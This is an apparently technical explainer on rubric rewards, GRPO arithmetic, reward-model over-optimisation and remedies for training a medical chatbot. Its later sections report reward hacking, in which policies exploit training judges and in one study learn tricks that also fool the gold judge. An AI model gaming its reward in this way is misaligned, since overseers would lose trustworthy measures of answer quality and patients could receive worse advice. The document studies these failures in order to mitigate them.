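The wording of a pitfall has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation". But they told the model that wrote the rubrics to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give them negative weights. If a developer kept that wording but used a weight of +0.9, the reward would go up whenever an answer made the mistake.

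Instead of adding up verdicts, developers can give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge then decides how much each criterion matters, and it could give the 780-unit answer a 2 because the dose outweighs everything else. This method also takes fewer calls to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues scored 16 answers per question with medical rubrics that average 7.5 criteria, so checking one criterion at a time would take about 120 calls per question instead of 16. The disadvantage is that developers can't see why an answer got a 6.

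### How well rubric rewards work

Gunjal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Models rather than experts wrote the rubrics from reference answers, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science, and GPT-4o-mini scored answers during training. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, they reported a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a plain rating with no rubric. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science.

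A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained the same model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
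| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

Compared with plain rating, showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it by 8.1 points to 32.0%. The difference between the two is far too small to be meaningful, so a rubric that a model writes from the question alone seems to help about as much as one good answer. A rubric based on the reference answer raised the score about four points more than either.

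The physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than the best model-written ones, even though HealthBench grades answers against physicians' rubrics of the same kind. This doesn't show that models write better rubrics, because a difference of one point may be chance. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another, apparently with the same set-up. The model-written rubrics also relied on expert knowledge, since they came from reference answers.

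GPT-4o-mini also graded the evaluation, so every policy in the table except the imitator may have gained partly by learning that judge's quirks. HealthBench also awards points by rubric, which favours a policy that has learned to cover the items on a checklist. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which mostly avoids both problems because a program can check the answer letters.

Rubrics help some weak judges a good deal. When Qwen-7B was the training judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With Qwen-14B the difference was only 0.1 points, but the benefit doesn't simply shrink as judges get larger. Rubrics specific to each question also worked better than a fixed list of criteria, such as accuracy and concision, used for every question.

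### Adding up verdicts or judging the whole

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with one rating for the whole rubric, and they say fixed weighted sums may be brittle. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by training Qwen3-4B on the same medical criteria combined in different ways. It reports coverage, the score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics, and appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One such criterion is whether an emergency referral is easy to find in the answer.

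| How the reward combines the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The single score beat the weighted sum on both measures, by almost 11 points on appropriateness. But every trained model scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness, so the single score only reduced the loss from training.

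Grouping criteria keeps a separate verdict for each one but stops easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one. In the warfarin rubric, the developers could put the bleeding warning and the ban on anti-inflammatory drugs in one group worth 1.9, which an answer earns only by meeting both. Answer A would still get 0.90, but the naproxen answer would fall from 0.45 to 0.10 and the evasive answer from 0.31 to 0. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a related approach. It reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer fails others that the criterion depends on, so someone has to map those dependencies first.

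*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally for a separate verdict on each criterion, because a single verdict dilutes them. If an answer adds the bleeding warning but gets worse in three other ways, the overall verdict may not change, and the policy learns nothing about the warning. This argument concerns comparisons between answers, and the medical results above suggest the opposite.

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, found little difference between the two methods. They trained Qwen3-14B on heart-related questions and tested it on 500 from HealthBench. Accuracy rose from 36.2% to 39.6% with the weighted sum and to 41.2% with one score for the whole rubric, but the gap between the two was well within the margin of error. With their own formula, accuracy reached 50.2%. The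 formula takes the share of positive points earned, subtracts half the share of negative points, raises the result to the power 1.2 and adds a bonus for longer rubrics.

They credit much of the improvement to the bonus, but this can't be right if they used GRPO as they describe it. Their version subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same question, then divides by the spread of those rewards. All answers to a question share one rubric, so the bonus multiplies all their rewards by the same number, and the division cancels it. The separate penalty for negative criteria is a more likely cause. Their weighted sum also gave pitfalls a weight of +0.9, and if they kept the pitfalls' original wording, the sum rewarded answers for making those mistakes.

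The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged answers during both training and testing. As a separate check, a clinician among the co-authors reviewed 56 answers from the best model and found 61% clinically acceptable. Another 14% of the 56 could have caused serious or life-threatening harm if someone had acted on them without further clinical advice.

### Weights and judges

The weights in a rubric may not matter much in training, although experts put considerable effort into them. Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% on HealthBench with importance labels and 38.8% without them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing the medical rubric's weights lowered appropriateness only from 26.0 to 25.3. Removing criteria seems to matter more, since Gunjal and colleagues got 34.9% when they cut the rubrics down to their essential items.

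One reason may be that a criterion's assigned weight doesn't match its actual influence on the reward. Many developers score a criterion by the judge's confidence that the answer meets it, instead of a yes or no. Suppose the judge's average confidence in the bleeding warning is 0.95 when the warning is there and 0.05 when it isn't, while for "uses a reassuring tone" the averages are 0.60 and 0.40. The difference is 0.90 for the warning and 0.20 for the tone, so with equal weights the warning affects the reward four and a half times as much. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this difference the reward gain, and a criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain.

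When Fan and colleagues corrected for this by using the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, with Mistral-7B as the judge. This is partly because a small gain usually means the judge is unsure, and scaling up the gain also scales up the judge's errors. Their method instead limits how much any one criterion can separate two answers. Replacing the judge's confidence with a plain yes or no reduced the share to 31.4%, because it produces many ties. Developers who can read the judge's probabilities should probably use them.

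The choice of judge can matter more than any of these details. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues with five judges, each giving one score for the whole rubric. The untrained model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

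Averaging two judges' scores gave 0.307, worse than the better judge alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers with the largest disagreement between the two raised the result to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from a different pair of judges, using a similar filter and weighting each judge's scores by its confidence.

Judging each criterion separately also takes time. In Ahmadi and colleagues' experiment, judging took up most of a 26-hour training run. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which criteria would best distinguish the answers. Judging only half of the criteria kept the average score within 0.1 points of the score from judging them all.

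### When a program can check the answer

Gunjal and colleagues note that a checkable answer is the simplest rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program in place of the judge. If a question has one correct answer in a standard form, and the user needs nothing else, a reward model is unnecessary. Examples of such answers are the dose of a drug for a given body weight, the billing code for a diagnosis, or a company's debt ratio from its accounts. The program takes almost no compute to run, and persuasive prose can't raise the score of a wrong answer.

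The answer key has to be right, though. In *RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model wrote medical questions and answers from retrieved literature, and another copy trained on them. An independent judge rated 84% of the accepted questions as valid, excluding those it was unsure about. A program that compares responses with the answer keys for the other 16% may reward mistakes.

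Exact comparison is also too strict when an answer can be worded in many ways. A program that checks for "myocardial infarction" will reject "heart attack" unless someone has listed the synonyms. A judge model given the reference answer handles this well. Using one means relying on a reward model again, but its task is much easier than scoring answers without a reference.

A correct final answer isn't always enough. Pan and colleagues argue that in complex reasoning the steps matter as much as the answer, and a reward for the answer alone gives no information about the steps. In finance, a valuation may use the wrong year's revenue and a growth rate that happens to cancel the error. The total is correct, but the method will fail on the next company, and an auditor would reject it. In medicine, a chatbot can state the correct dose but leave out the warning needed to use it safely. When there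 are only a few possible answers, the policy can also guess correctly.

### A reward that pays for reasoning only when the answer is right

In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO to apply the American College of Radiology's guidelines on which scans suit which patients. Given a condition and a scan, the model has to choose one of three labels: usually appropriate, may be appropriate, or usually not appropriate. The researchers took about 1,800 cases from the guidelines on 30 conditions, along with the experts' justifications.

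They compared several rewards. The simplest gave credit for the correct label and for putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags, both of which a program can check. Another added a score from a small judge model that compared the policy's reasoning with the experts' justification. If the label, formatting and reasoning scores count equally, a wrong answer with ideal reasoning and correct formatting earns two thirds of the maximum.

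The third reward multiplies instead of adding. For each sentence of the experts' reasoning, a program finds the most similar sentence in the policy's reasoning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). It averages these similarities and multiplies the result by 1 if the label is correct and by 0 if it isn't:

joint reward = (1 if the label is correct, otherwise 0) × average similarity to the experts' reasoning

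If the best similarities for three expert sentences are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7. The policy receives this 0.7 only if its label is correct, and any credit for the format is separate.

The table gives F1 scores on the test cases. Macro F1 weights all three labels equally, and weighted F1 weights each by how common it is.

| Model | Macro F1 (%) | Weighted F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format rewards | 33.5 | 37.1 |
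| The same, with study abstracts in the prompt | 45.6 | 56.6 |
| Abstracts, plus the judge's reasoning score | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Abstracts and the joint reward | 51.6 | 65.6 |
| Imitation training only | 36.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no fine-tuning | 47.0 | 53.7 |

About 64% of the cases have the label "usually not appropriate". A program that always gave this label would score about 26% on macro F1 and 50% on weighted F1. The policy trained only on labels and format had a lower weighted F1 than that. Tziakouri and Menolascina report that their joint-reward model improved macro F1 by 18% over this policy, meaning 18 percentage points. Twelve of those points came from the extra information in the abstracts, and the joint reward added the other six.

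Adding and multiplying worked about equally well here. Training with the joint reward took 1.3 times as long as training the simplest version, compared with 1.8 times for the version with a judge. However, similarity is a crude measure of reasoning, because "the radiation risk outweighs the benefit" and "the benefit outweighs the radiation risk" have very similar embeddings. The researchers acknowledge that both methods can miss logical errors.

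On four conditions that were not in the training data, the joint-reward model scored 44.5% on macro F1, while the much larger untrained Llama scored 51.7%. The joint-reward model was slightly ahead on the weighted measure. Four conditions are too few to show which model would do better on new guidelines.

When a reward combines program checks with a judge's scores, the two can also differ in scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward in which programs check some criteria and a judge scores the others 0, 0.5 or 1. Programs that measure text similarity can give more than 0.9 both to an answer with one mistake and to an answer with ten, so those criteria hardly affect the ranking. The remedy is to stretch the scores within each group of answers, with a safeguard so that the best of several answers that all fail an essential criterion can't get full marks.

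### What a wrong diagnosis earns in RSIMed

Dai and colleagues used a more elaborate mixture in *RSIMed*, which trains a model to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records. Their reward is the sum of seven parts. The last column shows each part's score for a wrong answer that is boxed (marked as final in the required format) and gets top marks for its reasoning.

| Part | Checked by | Maximum | Wrong diagnosis |
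|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | Program | 0.20 | 0 |
| Names the same disease | Judge | 0.10 | 0 |
| Equally specific diagnosis | Judge | 0.05 | 0 |
| Grade for the answer, 1 to 5 | Judge | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Grade for the reasoning, 1 to 5 | Judge | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Final answer in a box | Program | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Similarity to the reference | Embeddings | 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.40 to 0.45 |

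A wrong diagnosis earns 0.40 to 0.45 out of 1. Half of that is for the box, and 0.05 comes from a grading scale that starts at 1, not 0, so the worst answer gets a fifth of the marks. The judge sees the reference diagnosis when it grades the reasoning and may well mark down an argument for the wrong disease. If it gives the reasoning the lowest grade, the total is 0.28 to 0.33.

A correct diagnosis earns 1.00 if it uses the reference's exact words and gets top marks on everything else. A correct diagnosis in different words loses the 0.20 for an exact match and gets 0.75 to 0.80, so right answers normally still score well above wrong ones. Credit for including the box has no effect once every answer has one, because training compares answers to the same question with each other.

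Questions that the policy always gets wrong are a bigger problem. Suppose it writes eight wrong diagnoses, all boxed and equally far from the reference, and the judge scores the reasoning 5 in four of them and 3 in the rest. Leaving out similarity, the rewards are 0.40 and 0.34. Dai and colleagues, like Ahmadi and colleagues, subtract the average and divide by the spread, so these rewards become +1 and −1. Under a simple right-or-wrong reward, four correct and four wrong answers would also get +1 and −1. The policy therefore learns to argue better for a wrong diagnosis as strongly as it would learn to give the right one if half its answers were correct.

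Under the joint reward of Tziakouri and Menolascina, all eight would get zero for their reasoning and the policy would learn nothing from the question. That is safer, but it makes the hardest questions useless for training. The additive reward can favour a near miss, such as a diagnosis in the right family of diseases, over an unrelated guess. A reasonable compromise would be to keep partial credit for the answer but give credit for reasoning only when the diagnosis is correct.

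The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 2,452 hospital admissions rose from 33.4% to 42.1% after imitation training and to 51.6% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6, which had no training on this task, reached 39.9% at its best setting. GPT-5.5 assigned the final grades, rather than the judge used in training.

These results are weak evidence about the reward formula, because Dai and colleagues didn't try other weights or remove any of its parts. When they used reinforcement learning on the labelled hospital cases alone, accuracy peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 13.3%. They attribute the better result to the steady supply of new questions. The full training lowered the model's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of broader clinical work, from 0.291 to 0.280, while training without the imitation stage raised it to 0.303.

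## Fine-tuning a model against the score

Once the hospital's developers have a score they are willing to use, they can train the chatbot to raise it. Most of the training runs described so far used GRPO, and its arithmetic explains much of what can go wrong.

### One GRPO update

Suppose the chatbot writes four answers to the warfarin question and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that answer:

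advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The average score is 0.6. The squared differences from it are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09. Their average is 0.045, which has a square root of 0.212. The best answer gets 0.3 / 0.212 = +1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the two in the middle get 0. This is the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would give ±1.22 for the best and worst answers, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on which divisor is used.

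The update then makes every token of the best answer more likely and every token of the worst one less likely. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the warning about bleeding gets the same credit as a pointless closing line. Training distinguishes the useful parts from the rest only over many questions.

Now suppose the four answers are nearly identical and differ in score by only 0.01.

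| Answer | Score, varied answers | Advantage | Score, similar answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +1.41 | 0.61 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −1.41 | 0.59 | −1.41 |

Dividing by the spread makes small differences count as much as large ones, as with the wrong diagnoses in *RSIMed*. If answer 1 in the second group scored higher only because it said "certainly" instead of "sure", the chatbot learns to say "certainly" as strongly as it learned, from the first group, to give good advice. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would still leave the advantages at ±1.39.

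*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the extreme case for eight answers. If seven tie and one scores slightly higher, that one gets +2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same values they would get if it were right and the rest were wrong. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, and in the table that variance is 900 times smaller for the similar answers.

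One fix is to skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the table would then be ±0.3 and ±0.01. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes what the algorithm optimises. However, *Part I* (2025) explains that emphasising the differences within a group keeps the training signal usable when rewards are sparse. Another fix is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions, which leaves trivial differences small.

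### Scores that are too fine

The other way to deal with trivial differences is to remove them from the score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. When scoring answers to a question that asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. If a GRPO group included both champions, the chatbot would learn to avoid answering Farah, even though that answer is correct.

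Their method scores each answer four times, with a random 2% of the reward model's internal units switched off each time. If an answer's scores vary a lot, they are uncertain. The method uses this variation to estimate the probability that two answers' scores are within a chosen distance of each other. It then groups answers into clusters in which every pair is probably that close, and replaces each answer's score with its cluster's rank. The four similar answers in the table would probably share a cluster, get equal rewards and cause no update.

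Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on the part of *RewardBench 2* whose questions have several correct answers. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by less than 10% of the spread for that question.

| Reward model | Better answer scored higher (%), before → after | Equally good answers scored as equal (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 |
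| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 |

Viswanathan and colleagues describe the losses in the middle column as modest. That is fair for the Skywork models but not for GRM, which lost 14 points.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on the raw and clustered scores. In 24 comparisons on maths and instruction-following tests, clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in ten and never worse by that much. However, this threshold excludes a large drop in one comparison, where clustering lowered the average maths score from 51.6 to 33.4 but the standard deviation was 28 points because one of the three runs had collapsed.

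Much of the benefit also came from limiting the harm done by training. With ArmoRM and a strong KL penalty, the model's maths score fell from 47.2 before training to 20.8 after training on raw scores, but only to 45.1 after training on clustered ones. Clustering made GRPO 15% slower, which is a small drawback for protection against a bad run.

### How far each method moves the policy

Best-of-n, DPO and reinforcement learning can optimize the score to very different degrees, even when they use the same preferences. The usual measure is the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting model. This is the average, over answers the new policy generates, of the log ratio of the new policy's probability to the starting model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

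In the earlier example with two possible answers, the starting model wrote each half the time. A new policy that writes A 57% of the time is 0.01 nats away from the starting model, one that writes it 82% of the time is 0.22 nats away, and one that writes it 95% of the time is about 0.5 nats away.

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the distance. An answer that beats a share F of the starting model's answers becomes n × F^(n−1) times as likely to be the one the system returns. With n = 16, the very best answer becomes 16 times as likely, and a median answer about one two-thousandth as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

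KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) treats the formula as an upper bound.

| Answers per question | Distance from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Best-of-n applies weak optimization pressure, because each additional nat of KL divergence from the starting model takes nearly three times as many answers. It can also choose only among answers the starting model can already write. If the chatbot asks about the patient's warfarin dose in 1% of its answers, a sample of 16 has only a 15% chance of including such an answer.

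DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Pan and colleagues list this as a weakness because the pairs don't adapt as the policy changes, but it also means the policy isn't constantly generating new answers for a flawed scorer to grade.

Reinforcement learning optimizes the score most aggressively. The model generates new answers throughout training, and each update builds on the last, so small changes accumulate. Without a penalty, the model's distance from its starting point grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

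The KL penalty subtracts β times this distance from the average score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the reward model's score is usually added at the end of the answer, while the penalty is applied at each token. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward.

### Over-optimisation and the gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens under this pressure. The experiment needed far more labels than people could supply, so the researchers used a reward model of 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against a small model and used the gold model to check whether the policy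 was really improving.

The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which is over-optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets how fast the policy improves at first, and b sets how soon it stops improving. (b is unrelated to the penalty weight β.) With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 answers per question, and the whole gain is gone by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

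Larger reward models had a lower b, so their policies peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement, but repeating the same comparisons four times gave none. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

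Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where patterns it learned no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may be better up to 300 words and worse after that. They reach this conclusion because random error alone can't explain the fall. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the gold score keeps rising at half the rate of the reward model's score.

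They also found that distance is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning had to move much further than best-of-n for the same gain. The two looked similar when plotted against the small model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

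### Newer versions of the experiment

All those models belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models of up to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

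where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed distance in nats. Moving further than the data support gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

Their theory gives a rough estimate of how much fine-tuning the hospital's data can support. If the hospital has 3,000 comparisons and one in a hundred of the labelled answers bears on any given question, the supported distance is about log 30, or 3.4 nats, which is roughly that of best-of-80 sampling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 5.7 nats. These figures are only a guide to scale, since nobody knows the true share of relevant answers.

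The square root of log M fitted the peak gold scores only slightly better than log M (0.992 against 0.990, where 1 is a perfect fit), so the exact formula is uncertain. It's much clearer that growth is slow, because a curve rising with the square root of M reached only 0.803. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they simulated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a policy.

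In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO. Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, and their training judges were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on its scores. When the training judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their gold score collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but none prevented the collapse. The 14-billion-parameter judge had agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), so close agreement before training does not guarantee that the gold score will hold up during training.

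The gold score kept rising with judges that reasoned before scoring, but this did not show that they had solved the problem. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that one policy had learned tricks that also fooled the gold judge. This is a serious limitation of the whole design, because a gold model only approximates the truth, and with enough optimization a policy can learn to exploit it.

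### Why errors at the top matter most

A reward model's mistakes about good answers and bad ones affect fine-tuning unequally. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Chasing the Tail* to show that errors among high-scoring answers dominate the result.

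If the starting model's answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1, then after training 63% of the policy's answers come from the original top tenth and fewer than 1% from the bottom half. A reward model that ranks the better half of the answers in reverse order has a pairwise accuracy of 75%, because it gets a pair wrong only when both answers fall in that half. A reward model that reverses the worse half instead has the same accuracy for the same reason.

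| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Starting answers that the trained policy's answers beat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 | 90 |
| Worse half reversed | 75 | 90 |
| Better half reversed | 75 | 60 |

The policy moves 1.3 nats in all three cases. A developer who looked only at pairwise accuracy could not choose between the two faulty models. The example assumes that bad answers never get top scores. The harm is greater when they do, for example when a fluent answer that recommends naproxen gets a top score.

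Pairs of excellent answers are hard to find because the starting model rarely writes them, so Zhang and colleagues used answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, compared two answers that scored highly on it, and turned their differences into new criteria. For a patient with serious symptoms, one new criterion was whether the answer called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

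They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on about 5,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 1,100 finance questions. The last two columns show scores on HealthBench and on the finance part of PRBench.

| Training | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| Imitating a strong model's answers | 0.300 | 0.222 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 0.291 | 0.269 |
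| Refined on one pair from a strong model | 0.316 | 0.284 |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 0.351 | 0.302 |

In medicine, reinforcement learning with the unrefined rubric did no better than plain imitation, so its advantage over imitation came entirely from refining the rubric. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late in training.

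The refined rubrics were still poor at comparing good answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of pairs of good answers, up from 40.3% before refinement. On pairs of weaker answers, they agreed 69.8% of the time. Ties counted as errors, so these figures can fall below 50%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and supplied the preferences, so agreement with physicians could well be lower.

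### KL penalties

A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't correct the score. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a policy trained with a penalty had the same gold score as an unpenalised one at the same distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent the collapse with their judges. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general objection that a policy kept close to its starting point is still maximising the wrong thing. It also notes that some recent large training runs use no penalty, though one of its two examples rewarded answers by fixed rules, which are harder to exploit than a learned score.

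Stopping early is still useful. In experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, increasing β from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the maths score with GRM's raw rewards from 39.5 to 48.5. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference during training, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the policy, worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

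### Groups of reward models

Averaging several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

where J is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. A panel of four that they tested was worth only about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only 1.8.

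Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If five reward models all give extra points for advice to consult a pharmacist, they will agree, and their average score will contain the full error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the group's own scores can't expose such an error, so the developers need an outside check.

Averaging the scores of several judges produced small measured gains. A very weak model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school maths questions, and the answer with the highest average score from five judges was correct for 10% of the questions. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37%. The 10% was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average result for single judges, and more complex ways of combining the scores were not reliably better than the plain mean.

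Developers can also use a more pessimistic score than the mean. Suppose four reward models give an answer 2.0 and a fifth gives it −1.0. The mean is 1.4 and the lowest score is −1.0. A compromise subtracts the sample variance divided by 2β from the mean, which gives 0.5 with β = 1. When β is small, the result can be lower than any of the five scores. With β = 0.2, for example, it is −3.1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula, each with a different assumption about how wrong the reward models could be. The paper derives the formula but doesn't use it to train a policy.

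### Capped rewards

A cap removes the incentive to chase extreme scores, which are the most likely to be wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues tested a version that clipped the most extreme 20% of scores, using reward models they had trained to favour hedging words such as "possibly". Clipping worked well when a tenth of the training pairs rewarded hedging, but it severely harmed correctness when a fifth did. A cap also leaves small differences below it unchanged, so GRPO still amplifies them.

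### Refreshed data

The remaining option is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if developers cover the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. The final gold score rises by

b × d × log k

Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen, so the early refreshes add the most. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

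Still, of these remedies, only refreshing gives the reward model new information about the answers the policy now writes. The hospital could periodically pause training and have physicians compare the chatbot's highest-scoring answers, where errors do the most damage. At the pace of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, 300 comparisons would take one physician about ten hours.

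## How a model earns a high score without better answers

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. When the score comes from a rubric, this can happen through judge error, where the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. It can also happen through rubric omission, where an answer meets more of the criteria but gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Developers need to know which problem they have, because a better judge reduces judge error but doesn't fix rubric omission.

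In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in the same training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics.

### The exploitation rate

The training judge supplies the scores that the policy learns to raise. In each field, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with a cheap, weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then re-scored the answers with a reference panel of stronger judges that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judging.

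On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. These figures don't measure agreement on the policy's answers after training, though a developer might well accept the cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, based on them.

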